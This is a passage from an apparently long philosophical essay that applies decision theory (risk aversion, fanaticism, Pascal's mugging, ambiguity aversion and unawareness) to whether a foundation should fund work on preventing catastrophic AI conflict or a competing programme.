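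Another axiom of expected utility is *continuity*. If an option is wrong to choose, a very slight change in the probabilities should not make it acceptable. Risk-weighting satisfies this axiom as long as *r* has no sudden jumps. Maximin violates it, since even a one-in-a-billion remaining risk can move the conflict programme from clearly better to merely equal.

The same tie violates a more basic rule against choosing stochastically dominated options, because the conflict programme stochastically dominates doing nothing. Tarsney regards this rule as almost entirely uncontroversial, and Buchak's theory obeys it despite violating the sure-thing principle.

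Minimax regret has a different weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the condition that an acceptable option must remain acceptable when other options are removed. Minimax regret violates this condition, because it selected the gains programme when a reckless race to deploy AI was an option and the conflict programme when the race was not.

### Caution on other people's behalf

Harsanyi, who criticized maximin, also proved a theorem that bears on milder kinds of risk aversion. It assumes that each person's interests, and the choices of whoever acts for them, obey expected utility theory. It also assumes that an option is better overall if it is better for each person, given the uncertainty, and that everyone counts equally. It follows that the overall utility of an outcome is the sum of everyone's individual utilities.

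The person acting for the group may not add caution of their own. If people dislike gambling with their health or income, their individual utilities already reflect this. The theorem therefore limits the freedom that the axioms left open, because a foundation that counts losses double can't justify doing so by appealing to impartial concern unless the people affected also count them double.

The difference matters most for risks that threaten everyone at once. Suppose 8 billion people face a 1% chance of a war that would kill them all, and a government could prevent it with a measure certain to kill 150 million people chosen at random. The expected number of deaths from war is 80 million. If the government weights the number of survivors by *r*(*p*) = *p*², the risk of war scores 0.99² × 8 billion, or 7.84 billion, and the measure scores 7.85 billion. The government therefore adopts the measure,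 which raises each person's chance of dying from 1% to almost 1.9%.

Someone who uses risk-weighting can reject Harsanyi's theorem by rejecting expected utility theory, but this doesn't help them defend the measure in the example. If all that matters to each person is their own survival, the measure is worse for everyone whatever their attitude to risk. A defender of the measure has to say that it matters whether people die together, not only how likely each is to die.

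There are two good reasons to say so. If everyone dies, no later generations will be born, and people may care whether anyone outlives them. The first reason takes the choice outside Harsanyi's original theorem, which covers only a fixed population. Later work extends his approach to populations that vary, but economists and philosophers disagree about how to value additional people. Both reasons also make the loss from the war larger than 8 billion separate deaths, and expected value can count the larger loss without any risk aversion. The measure might be right if it used a larger number for the loss.

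### When the rest of the world is uncertain

Tarsney defends expected value with much weaker assumptions than Harsanyi does. He assumes only that we should not choose dominated options and that we are very uncertain about the value of the rest of the universe.

His simplest example is a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. By itself, it does not dominate doing nothing, but it can when a large and very uncertain background value is added to the outcome. For any given level of total value, the gamble raises the total to that level if it succeeds and the background is up to two units short. It drops the total below that level if it fails and the background is less than one unit above. If background values near each level are about equally likely, the first case is about twice as probable as the second, so the gamble makes the total more likely to reach every level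 and dominates doing nothing.

The background needs fairly heavy tails as well as a wide spread. Tarsney argues that its tails are heavy, because someone who gives any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution ends up with heavy tails overall.

Dominance then comes close to expected value when the probabilities are moderate. Tarsney supposes that the background is 95% likely to lie within a range of only 1,000 lives. If a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people, expected value favours it when the smaller chance is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing when that chance is above about 25.2%. If the gamble could save 2,000 people instead, the thresholds are 0.025% for expected value and about 0.3% for dominance. When the choice is between a long shot at an enormous prize and a sure gain, the long shot dominates only if its probability is above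 roughly the sure gain divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. Below that probability, the chooser may refuse the long shot however large the prize.

In the worked example, the gains programme dominates the conflict programme if the middle half of the background spans more than about 1,400 units, assuming the same type of distribution. The foundation's exponent then makes no difference, because the worst worlds would mostly be those with a terrible background, and the gains programme would still add its 10 units in almost all of them.

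If catastrophic conflict had a value of −10,000, the conflict programme would dominate once the middle half of the background spanned about 2,800 units. Donors who care about the world as a whole but avoid the programme because it will probably achieve nothing would then have to fund it. The threshold barely falls if the war is worse, since it depends mainly on the programme's 0.5% chance of preventing a war. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the middle half would have to span at least about 140,000 units, however terrible the war.

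### When the stakes are as large as the background

For someone deciding whether to save ten lives, almost any estimate of the background uncertainty is large enough. Tarsney notes that about 100 billion people have lived so far, and that nobody can say with confidence whether their lives were good on average. But the value of 100 in the worked example covers everything a peaceful civilization would go on to achieve. If that includes settling many planets, all of human history so far is tiny by comparison, and a background of 1,400 means uncertainty on the scale of fourteen such futures.

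Only other civilizations could create that much uncertainty. Tarsney cites an estimate that the universe is at least 7.7 times larger than the part we can observe, with no known upper limit, and nobody knows how many inhabited planets it contains. A foundation that takes this seriously and cares equally about everyone everywhere has little room for risk aversion about AI conflict. One that thinks we are probably alone, or that cares only about the future of life from Earth, may face stakes larger than its background uncertainty. If so, the dominance argument fails, and the foundation may still put the conflict programme first because it gives extra weight to catastrophe.

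Even a vast background may not be enough, because Tarsney's argument requires it to be independent of how the foundation's choice turns out. Some of the uncertainty about AI conflict is moral or philosophical, and it also affects the value of the background. If simulated minds can suffer, a threat carried out against them would be far worse than if they can't, and much of what happens elsewhere in the universe might be far worse too. The worst wars would then tend to coincide with the worst backgrounds, so a wide spread of possible backgrounds wouldn't guarantee that the option with the higher expected value dominates. A risk-averse foundation could still have reason to guard against the combination.

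## Does the case rest on tiny probabilities of enormous harm?

Someone who thinks AI conflict is very unlikely to cause astronomical suffering can still prioritize preventing it, on the grounds that the harm would be vast enough to make up for the low probability. Expected value supports this argument however low the probability is, as long as the harm is proportionally greater. Suppose the chance of conflict in the worked example is one in ten billion instead of 1%, but conflict has a value of −10¹⁵. Halving the chance is then worth 50,000, while the gains programme is worth only 10. By expected value, the foundation should fund the conflict programme, although it has only a one in 20 billion chance of preventing a conflict.

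Philosophers call the view behind such choices *fanaticism*. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, some larger finite good would be better to have with that probability than the first good for certain. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes a matching view about harms, that for any probability above zero and any finite loss, some larger loss is so bad that risking it with that probability would be worse than suffering the first loss for certain. People can hold one view without the other, for instance if they think there is a limit to how good the world can be but no limit to how bad.

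The best-known illustration is Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway, and promises to repay him with an enormous number of extra happy days of life. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. But if Pascal maximizes expected value, the mugger only has to name a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts. In an earlier version by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the mugger claims to have magic powers and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people unless he gets five dollars.

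The threat version resembles the extortion that worries researchers on AI conflict. An AI system known to be fanatical about harms would give others a reason to threaten it with enormous harm, even if they had little chance of carrying out the threat. A fanatic can still refuse the mugger by arguing that a threat's credibility falls faster than its size grows. Whether this is true of AI conflict depends on how quickly conflicts become rarer as they become worse. That rate also determines whether a fat tail changes the foundation's choice.

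### Tiny risks under cautious rules

Risk-averse rules give a tiny chance of disaster more weight than its probability. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the one-in-ten-billion chance gets a weight almost exactly twice its probability. A rule that averages the worst 1% of cases gives it a weight a hundred times its probability, because the disaster falls entirely within that 1%.

| Rule | What the conflict programme adds | What the gains programme adds |
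|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50,000 | 10 |
| Risk-weighted value of the future, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 100,000 | 10 |
| Average of the worst 1% of cases | 5,000,000 | 10 |
| Risk-weighted value of the foundation's own difference, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 0.0000025 | 10 |

Only the last rule, which makes the foundation averse to achieving nothing, favours the gains programme, but it too would favour the conflict programme if the loss exceeded about 4 × 10²¹. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Buchak's rule multiplies a prize by a weight smaller than its probability but above zero, so a large enough prize always makes up for the low weight. Risk-weighting can change how large the stakes have to be, but it can't prevent fanaticism unless the value of outcomes has a limit.

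### The devil's fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of avoiding fanaticism is also hard to accept. They imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that has a 99.9% chance of working, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability about 0.1% lower again, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

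There are three possible responses. A *reckless* person accepts every trade and prefers the final ticket to the original one, which is fanaticism. A *timid* person refuses at some point, and must then say that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third response is to accept each trade as an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. This gives up *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this response aside.

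The same argument works for harms. A 99.9% chance of a war ten times as bad seems worse than the certainty of the original war, and a slightly smaller chance of a war a hundred times as bad seems worse still. If each step makes things worse, a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of some unimaginably bad war is worse than the certainty of the original war.

Refusing a step has an odd consequence for efforts to make conflict milder. Someone who is timid about harms must sometimes refuse to replace a possible war with a far milder one if that makes war even slightly more likely. For at least some milder wars, this holds however terrible the original war and however slight the increase. That seems an unreasonable basis for rejecting an agreement to settle disputes by simulation.

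Wilkinson uses a similar chain to defend fanaticism, but admits that some people will find it easier to reject one of the trades than to accept the conclusion. The other arguments in the paper are meant for them.

### Scale and ancient Egypt

Suppose someone says that a one in a million chance of a benefit, however large, is never better than a certain benefit of 100. Wilkinson asks how they would compare the same chance with a certain benefit of 1. If a large enough benefit could make the chance better than a certain 1, a benefit 100 times larger should make it better than a certain 100, because the two choices differ only in scale. They have said that it doesn't, so their ranking depends on the scale of the choice.

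They could avoid this by saying that a one in a million chance of any prize is never better than a sure benefit, however small. But then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two almost equal probabilities where the tiniest benefit at the higher one is at least as good as the largest prize at the lower one. Nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to follow such a rule.

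Wilkinson next argues that if people reject fanaticism, what they should do can depend on how much they know about past events that their choice can't affect. In some cases, they will say that a long shot is no better than a sure good. But if they are uncertain enough about how much happiness and suffering there was in ancient Egypt, the long shot can stochastically dominate the sure good once they add the value of those past events to both options. They must then prefer the long shot, unless they are willing to choose a dominated option. This argument applies Tarsney's result about background uncertainty.

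Research on the distant past can make this stranger. Suppose the chooser is uncertain how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have much left to discover. If they spent years finding out exactly, they would judge the long shot no better than the sure good, whatever they had learned. They know this in advance, yet until they do the research they must prefer the long shot. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

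### Russell's objections

Russell replies that the principles behind these arguments also create problems for fanaticism. One principle is that events a choice can't affect should never matter to that choice. The counterexample uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible results adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Fanatics who don't use expected value can construct a similar game with prizes that grow fast enough.

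Now suppose someone first tosses a separate coin. The heads ticket lets you play the game if this coin lands heads, the tails ticket lets you play if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good. Also suppose that something will happen in a distant galaxy that is worth exactly what the heads ticket pays. The two choices then lead to these totals.

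| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the heads ticket | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Choose the tails ticket | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

The tails ticket is now better by stochastic dominance, although only events in another galaxy have changed. So either the principle that distant events never matter is false, or the total of happy lives isn't all that matters. Russell thinks this should also reduce our confidence in the intuition about Egypt.

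The argument about the Indus Valley has a similar problem. It relies on the principle that if an option would be no better than another whatever you learned, then it is no better now. Two St Petersburg games that use different coins are equally good beforehand. But the first will pay a finite amount, and the second is worth more than any finite amount, so after learning the result of the first you would always wish you had chosen the second. Fanatics can therefore also know in advance that they will change their minds.

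Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* answers the first objection by restricting the principle to distant events that are statistically independent of the options' outcomes. This excludes the distant galaxy in the counterexample, because the same coin determines both its value and the value of the tickets. The principle still covers events in ancient Egypt, which are unrelated to how a present-day gamble turns out, so the argument from Egypt still leads to fanaticism.

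Wilkinson also gives a reason for drawing the line there. If the distant events are independent, then whatever happened in Egypt, the chooser faces the same two options with a fixed amount added to every outcome, and that shouldn't change which option is better. With the two St Petersburg games, learning how the first turned out replaces a gamble with a fixed prize, so the options are no longer the same.

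The repaired argument is plausible, but it is hard for a risk-averse foundation to accept. Wilkinson acknowledges that the narrower principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies almost every verdict of expected value theory, whatever the probabilities. A foundation that accepts the argument can act on a one in ten billion chance of disaster if the stakes are large enough. But it cannot give disasters extra weight, so in the original example it has to fund the gains programme.

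### A rescue at sea

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* presents an argument that allows some risk aversion. In its example, a volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only rescue boat. You can certainly reach the small island, where one person lives. There is a one in three chance that the sea will be calm enough to reach the large island, where four people live.

Suppose you don't know who is on which island, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you go to the small island, each person has a 1 in 5 chance of rescue, or 3 in 15. If you go to the large island, each has a 4 in 5 chance of being there and you have a 1 in 3 chance of arriving, so each has a 4 in 15 chance of rescue. Going to the large island is therefore better for each of them. Learning who is on which island shouldn't change this, since it doesn't matter who is saved, so going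 to the large island is also better in the original case. The same reasoning works for any probability of reaching the large island, if enough people live there.

This argument appeals even to people who think individuals may ignore tiny probabilities of great benefits. Nobody on the islands has to trade a larger benefit against a smaller probability, because each person prefers a higher chance of survival.

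Kowalczyk limits the conclusion to rescues, which matters for AI conflict because the enormous numbers come from suffering on an astronomical scale or from future generations. Halving a one in ten billion chance of a war that would kill all of the about 8 billion people alive saves 0.4 lives on average. Extending the conclusion to future generations would mean dealing with people who may never exist, and it is unclear whether a war that prevents someone's birth harms that person as drowning would.

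### Ignoring small probabilities

A simple way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. A foundation that ignored anything less likely than one in a million would ignore the one-in-ten-billion chance of conflict and fund the gains programme.

The result depends on the threshold below which the foundation ignores probabilities. In the original example, a 2% threshold would also make the gains programme the better choice. The 1% chance of conflict would count as zero, so the conflict programme would be worth 100 and the gains programme 110, however terrible the conflict. Philosophers in this debate usually consider much lower thresholds. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the idea with 0.001%, at which the 1% chance counts in full.

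People often ignore risks of 1%, which Wilkinson considers a reason to distrust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Monton would ignore small probabilities because we live only once. Maximizing expected value may work out over an enormous number of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to benefit from gambles with odds of one in ten billion. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that if they all maximize expected value, even extreme long shots will eventually succeed. Like Zhao's long-run argument, this reply is less convincing when everyone is trying to prevent the same war.

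Whether the rule ignores a risk also depends on how risks are grouped. If the foundation ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.9%, it counts a 1% chance of war. But if it lists wars between states and wars between companies separately, at 0.5% each, it ignores both. Similarly, suppose AI systems have a million disputes, each with an independent one in a million chance of leading to catastrophe. Someone who considered the disputes one at a time would ignore every risk, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

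The philosophers Yoaav Isaacs and Petra Kosonen have objected that ignoring small probabilities can violate dominance. For instance, if the foundation could remove a one-in-ten-billion risk of disaster at no cost, under the rule doing so would be no better than leaving the risk in place.

A more careful rule, *tail discounting*, avoids most of these problems. It sets aside the worst and best results of each option up to a chosen probability, such as 0.01% at each end, and uses them only to break ties. Dividing wars into finer categories then makes no difference, and removing a risk while leaving everything else unchanged counts as an improvement. However, Beckstead and Thomas point out that a prize with a probability just above the threshold always counts for at least as much as one with a probability just below it, even if the second prize is astronomically larger.

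Kowalczyk suggests another reason to be uneasy about tiny probabilities, one that doesn't require rejecting fanaticism. Suppose a reliable expert says that your donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. Even if the expert's margin of error is only 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anything from 0.25 to 2.25, so you can't be confident that the donation is better than saving one life for certain.

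The uncertainty about AI conflict is far greater. If conflict has a value of −10¹⁵, the conflict programme beats the gains programme only when the probability is above about one in 50 trillion. A foundation's estimate of one in ten billion is about 5,000 times that threshold, but an estimate reached by guesswork could easily be wrong by that much.

### Limits on how bad things can get

Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism only if value has no limits. If no catastrophe can count as worse than −10,000, however many beings it affects, then halving a one in ten billion chance of catastrophe is worth almost nothing. With that limit, the conflict programme comes first only if the probability of conflict is above about 0.2%.

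Beckstead and Thomas find such a floor especially hard to believe, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of misery. It can also encourage terrible gambles. Suppose a loss of *L* counts as 10,000 × (1 − e^(−*L*/10,000)), which is close to *L* for small losses and approaches 10,000 for enormous ones. A certain loss of 50,000 then counts as about 9,933, while a 99% chance of losing 1,000,000 and a 1% chance of losing nothing counts as 9,900. Someone following this rule would take the gamble, even though it will almost certainly make the loss 20 times larger. A commander who followed the rule and expected to lose a war would have the same reason to escalate it.

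A floor also brings back the problem of distant events, because suffering in other galaxies would give the foundation less reason to prevent wars on Earth. If suffering elsewhere already had a value of −50,000, a war that added a loss of 1,000 would count as a loss of about 6, compared with about 950 without that suffering.

Limits on the value of good outcomes are easier to accept, and they favour the conflict programme because they make the gains programme's improvement count for less. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, makes a similar point about human extinction. Someone who believes value is limited and expects a very good future if humanity survives may prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain.

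Limiting how good outcomes can be, but not how bad they can be, leads to extreme fanaticism about harms. In Russell's example, a world with *n* happy lives has utility −2⁻ⁿ, where a negative *n* stands for unhappy lives. Under this function, events elsewhere never affect the choice. Each extra happy life adds half as much as the one before, so the total never rises above 0, but each extra unhappy life is twice as bad as the one before. A chance of one in 10²⁸ of 100 unhappy lives is then about as bad as seven unhappy lives for certain. The curve that Forethought recommends for AI systems has the same shape, so an AI system that applied it to unlimited losses would share this fanaticism.

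### Between fanaticism and its opposite

Tarsney considers the opposite view, *anti-fanaticism*, on which it would be irrational to give up a large enough sure benefit for a small enough change in the chance of anything else. Tarsney thinks the quantile rule is the version that best fits this view. It lines up the results of two options from worst to best and ignores any advantage that covers too small a share of the line. In the original example, the conflict programme is better over only half a percentage point of the line, where it leads to peace and the gains programme leads to conflict, while the gains programme is better over 99% of it. A foundation that ignored advantages covering half a percentage point or less would choose the gains programme even if conflict were a million times worse.

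The quantile rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose someone following it always accepts a sure gain of 1 in return for an extra one in a thousand chance of a loss, however large, and that one of a thousand tickets will be drawn at random. In the first deal, they gain 1 for certain but lose 1,001 if ticket 1 is drawn. The second deal has the same terms for ticket 2, and so on. After a thousand deals they have gained 1,000 but will lose 1,001 whichever ticket is drawn, so they are certain to end up worse off by 1. They preferred each new position to the one before, yet they must prefer the first to the last.

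Tarsney proves, from two very weak assumptions, that every form of anti-fanaticism faces this problem. The assumptions are that any outcome could be made slightly better or worse, and that getting a better outcome for sure is preferable to getting a worse one for sure. Tarsney concludes that those who dislike fanaticism should adopt a view between the two extremes, on which rationality doesn't require either choice. On this view, a person can have no preference between a sure benefit and a tiny change in the chance of disaster without considering them equally good. They can accept the first 999 deals, but each choice commits them to a preference, and these preferences, together with their original one, rule out the thousandth deal.

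On this middle view, a foundation that considers the probability of astronomical suffering tiny may fund either the conflict programme or the gains programme. The enormous stakes don't oblige it to choose the conflict programme. Tarsney claims to have shown that people can reject fanaticism without taking the opposite view, but he doesn't claim to have refuted fanaticism.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, goes further in response to Beckstead and Thomas. It argues that people can sometimes set formal decision theory aside without being irrational, especially when the values are huge. This is a reasonable reaction to paradoxes about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life. But a foundation would still need to know how large the values must be before the theory stops working, since a war that kills billions is also a huge loss,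 and governments plan for such wars.

### Which probability is tiny?

Two probabilities matter when someone tries to prevent AI conflict: the probability that catastrophic conflict happens and the probability that this person's effort prevents it. The second can be extremely small even when the first is not.

Tarsney compares preventing a catastrophe to voting. A candidate usually has a fair chance of winning anyway, and one vote raises that chance very slightly. Likewise, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving the dangers of this century, and a donation might raise it a little. Tarsney argues that we should care about how things turn out and not about the difference we make, so a donation is accurately described as making a small change in a probability of ordinary size. But Tarsney also thinks that anyone who finds expected value fanatical when the probability is tiny will have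 the same reaction when only the change is tiny.

The rules for ignoring small probabilities treat the two cases differently. Suppose the conflict programme in the original example needs ten million equal donations, which together lower the probability of conflict from 1% to 0.5%. Each donation then lowers it by one in 2 billion. The table compares this with the earlier cases, using a threshold of one in a million.

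| | The foundation in the original example | One of ten million donors | A one in ten billion risk of vast harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophic conflict | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Probability that the effort prevents it | 0.5% | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 20 billion |
| Counts under a rule that ignores unlikely states | Yes | No | No |
| Counts under tail discounting | Yes | Yes | No |

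A donor who ignores unlikely states will give nothing to the conflict programme, because the state in which this one donation prevents a war is too improbable. If all ten million donors reason this way, they miss the chance to cut the risk by half a percentage point. Tail discounting avoids this because the 1% chance of conflict is far above the threshold, so every reduction in it counts.

Dividing a programme into small donations doesn't change which programme has the higher expected value. If the gains programme also needs ten million donations, each donation to either programme does a ten-millionth of the good, and the gains programme is still ahead by 9.9 to 5.5. Giving to conflict prevention is therefore no more fanatical than voting, and a donor can prefer the gains programme in the original example without accusing anyone of fanaticism.

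The charge of fanaticism has more force when the conflict itself is extremely unlikely, because even a foundation that could remove the whole risk by itself, or all donors together, would then almost certainly achieve nothing. Whether the charge applies to work on AI conflict depends on which conflicts the work is meant to prevent. Few people would put the probability of a catastrophic war between states as low as one in ten billion, but threats carried out on an astronomical scale could be that unlikely. Giving such threats a probability of 0.2% and a value of −10,000 is an ordinary judgement about a rare disaster. But someone who thinks their probability is one in ten billion, and relies on a loss of 10¹⁵ to outweigh it, needs either fanaticism about harms or a reason to think that the probability is higher.

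## What follows when the probabilities are unknown?

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball and can bet on its colour.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
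| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Mogensen (2019) explains in *Maximal cluelessness* that no single probability for black fits both choices. A is better than B only if black is less likely than red. D is better than C only if black is more likely than red, because yellow pays under both. Economists call this pattern *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known chances over unknown ones. Like the Allais choices, it violates the sure-thing principle.

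The people who choose this way may be confused, or they may be responding sensibly to a lack of evidence. One way to represent that lack is to use all the probabilities the evidence allows instead of a single one. For a black ball, that means every number from 0 to 2/3. Similarly, if a foundation can say only that the probability of catastrophic AI conflict is between 0.1% and 10%, each of its options has a range of expected values.

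| Probability of conflict | No action | Conflict programme | Gains programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9 | 99.5 | 108.9 |
| 1% | 89 | 94.5 | 98.9 |
| 10% | −10 | 45 | −1 |

The gains programme is ahead by about 9 at the bottom of the range, and the conflict programme is ahead by 46 at the top.

### Judging by the least favourable probability

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people judge each option by its lowest expected value across the set of probabilities and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. This explains Ellsberg's bets, because at worst A is worth $33 and B nothing, while C is worth $33 and D $67. Under this rule, the foundation compares 45 for the conflict programme with −1 for the gains programme, so it funds the conflict programme.

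The worst-probability rule should appeal to defenders of conflict reduction more than ordinary maximin does, because it counts making a war less likely as a benefit. It also involves no aversion to risk as such, because the foundation uses ordinary expected value at each probability and is cautious only about which probability is right.

A drawback of the rule is that only the highest probability in the range affects the choice. When the foundation applies the rule to its two programmes, it acts as if conflict had a 10% chance, and it would fund the conflict programme whenever the highest probability it took seriously was above about 1.8%. Mogensen objects that rationality can't require such pessimism, even if it permits it.

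Mogensen also notes that the rule can make people pay to avoid free information. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and two AI systems fight this year, or if it lands tails and they don't. The chance of winning is 50% however likely the fight is, so the bet has an expected value of $50 and is better than a certain $40. But once you see the coin, your winnings depend entirely on whether the systems fight. If you have no idea how likely that is, the bet's lowest expected value is $0, and you would rather have the $40. You prefer the bet now but know that you will prefer the $40 whichever way the coin lands, so you would give up as much as $10 to choose before seeing it.

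A milder rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values, much as the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for the worst and best outcomes. With equal weights, the conflict programme scores 72 and the gains programme 54. The conflict programme ranks first whenever the lowest value gets more than about 17% of the weight. A foundation that gives it 17% acts as if conflict had a probability of 1.8%, the break-even point under expected value. Most people who feel any caution about unknown probabilities would probably go above 17%, but the weight, like the exponent in Buchak's rule, needs a justification from outside the rule.

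### Leaving options unranked

Another response is to accept that the evidence doesn't rank the two programmes. Under the *maximality rule*, which Mogensen considers at least as plausible as its rivals, a chooser prefers one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. Both programmes beat doing nothing across the whole range, so the foundation should not keep its money. But the gains programme has the higher expected value when the probability is below 1.8%, and the conflict programme does when it is above, so the foundation may fund either.

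This isn't the same as finding the programmes equally good. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Here, adding 1 to the value of every outcome of the gains programme doesn't make it the better choice, because the conflict programme is still much better at 10%.

The maximality rule can permit options that nobody should choose. Suppose the foundation could also split its money, but the waste from running two half-sized programmes would lower the value of every outcome by 1. The split is better than the conflict programme when conflict is unlikely and better than the gains programme when conflict is likely, so the rule permits it. Yet the split is never the best of the three, and tossing a coin to decide which programme gets all the money has a higher expected value at every probability in the range.

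The *liberal rule* avoids this by allowing only options that are best under at least one probability in the set. But no single probability makes both of the common choices in Ellsberg's example best, so the liberal rule forbids them, while maximality allows them.

Both rules can also lead someone to pass up a sure profit when choices come in sequence. In a case by the philosopher Adam Elga, one bet pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does, and another offers the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If the event's probability could be anything from 10% to 80%, each bet might lose money on average, so someone offered them one at a time may refuse both. But someone who follows the worst-probability rule and plans ahead takes both, knowing that accepting the first will make the second worth accepting.

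### When the conflict programme might backfire

So far we have assumed that the conflict programme halves the risk. Suppose instead that the foundation can't rule out that it raises the risk by half, perhaps because tools for verifying commitments encourage AI systems to lock in demands. At worst, the probability of conflict then rises from 10% to 15%, and the programme has an expected value of −65. That is below the −1 of the gains programme and the −10 of doing nothing, so the conflict programme now ranks below both under the worst-probability rule. It also ranks below the gains programme on any weighted average of lowest and highest values, because its highest value was already lower.

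At a 10% probability of conflict, the conflict-reduction programme has to remove at least 8% of the risk to match the gains programme. If it might have no effect, the cautious choice is the gains programme, even if the conflict-reduction programme would never do harm.

A range that includes −65 allows for the possibility that the programme is certain to backfire, and the foundation may know enough to rule that out. If it could say that the chance of a backfire was no more than 40%, and that the programme would otherwise halve the risk, the programme's lowest expected value would be 1, just above that of the gains programme. So the worst-probability rule can support work on AI conflict, but only with some evidence about what that work does.

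The foundation should also examine both programmes equally closely for backfire risks. Helping AI systems make profitable agreements could give them the means to make credible threats. If the gains programme might likewise raise the probability of conflict by half, its lowest expected value would be −56.5, close to the −65 of the conflict programme. If the foundation lists backfire risks for only one programme, ambiguity aversion will favour the other because it has received less scrutiny.

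DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* separates two ways an intervention can fail, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An intervention is *outcome-robust* if moving its target in the intended direction would be good. It is *implementation-robust* if it would move the target that way without doing greater harm elsewhere. AI safety work might lack outcome robustness if we can't tell whether a future under human control would be better than one under misaligned AI. It might lack implementation robustness if it made AI companies complacent, or if it raised the risk of a war between great powers fought with new weapons.

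Preventing conflict does well on outcome robustness if the conflict would involve threats carried out on a vast scale. It does less well if the conflict would simply end civilization, because a lasting tyranny could be worse. Implementation is the weaker point in both cases, because work on commitments, transparency and bargaining affects the abilities that make threats effective.

### Side effects that outweigh the aim

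Mogensen argues that the same trouble affects almost every attempt to do good. Make-A-Wish Foundation grants the wishes of critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that Against Malaria Foundation could do as much good as saving a young child's life for at most $3,197. Malaria nets seem the better choice on these figures, but saving a life also has effects that may last as long as humanity does. A priest in the German city of Passau reported that his predecessor had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

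It is hard to tell even whether the indirect effects of malaria nets are good or bad. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies differ on which effect is larger. A larger population puts more strain on nature but may produce more inventions. These changes could make human extinction slightly more or less likely.

Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, raising the risk by one in ten quadrillion cancels the benefit of saving a life. Nobody has evidence precise enough to rule out a change of that size in either direction. If one probability in the donor's set gives Make-A-Wish the higher expected value, the donor has no preference between the charities under maximality.

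Mogensen concedes that he can't prove that a reasonable set of probabilities must be so wide, and rests this step on intuition. The conclusion also depends on maximality and on giving enormous weight to the distant future. Mogensen doubts that there is good evidence that work aimed directly at long-term risks achieves its aims, so such work may not avoid this conclusion, even though its intended effect is on the same scale as its side effects. In the foundation's case, the doubt is whether the conflict programme halves the risk or raises it.

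### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni extended this line of thought in 2025 with an argument from *unawareness*. Calculating an expected value requires a list of possible outcomes, but many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, and we picture others only vaguely. For instance, "AI systems avoid war" covers many different futures, some wonderful and some terrible.

According to this argument, we are justified in preferring one action to another for the sake of everyone affected only if we have grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner, with the same evidence but able to weigh every consequence, would give that action the higher expected value. If our picture of the consequences is too vague, we have no such grounds for either action, and we can't call them equal. DiGiovanni holds that our picture of how any action affects the whole future is that vague. It follows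 that concern for everyone's welfare alone never justifies preferring one action to another. People can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion for those near them.

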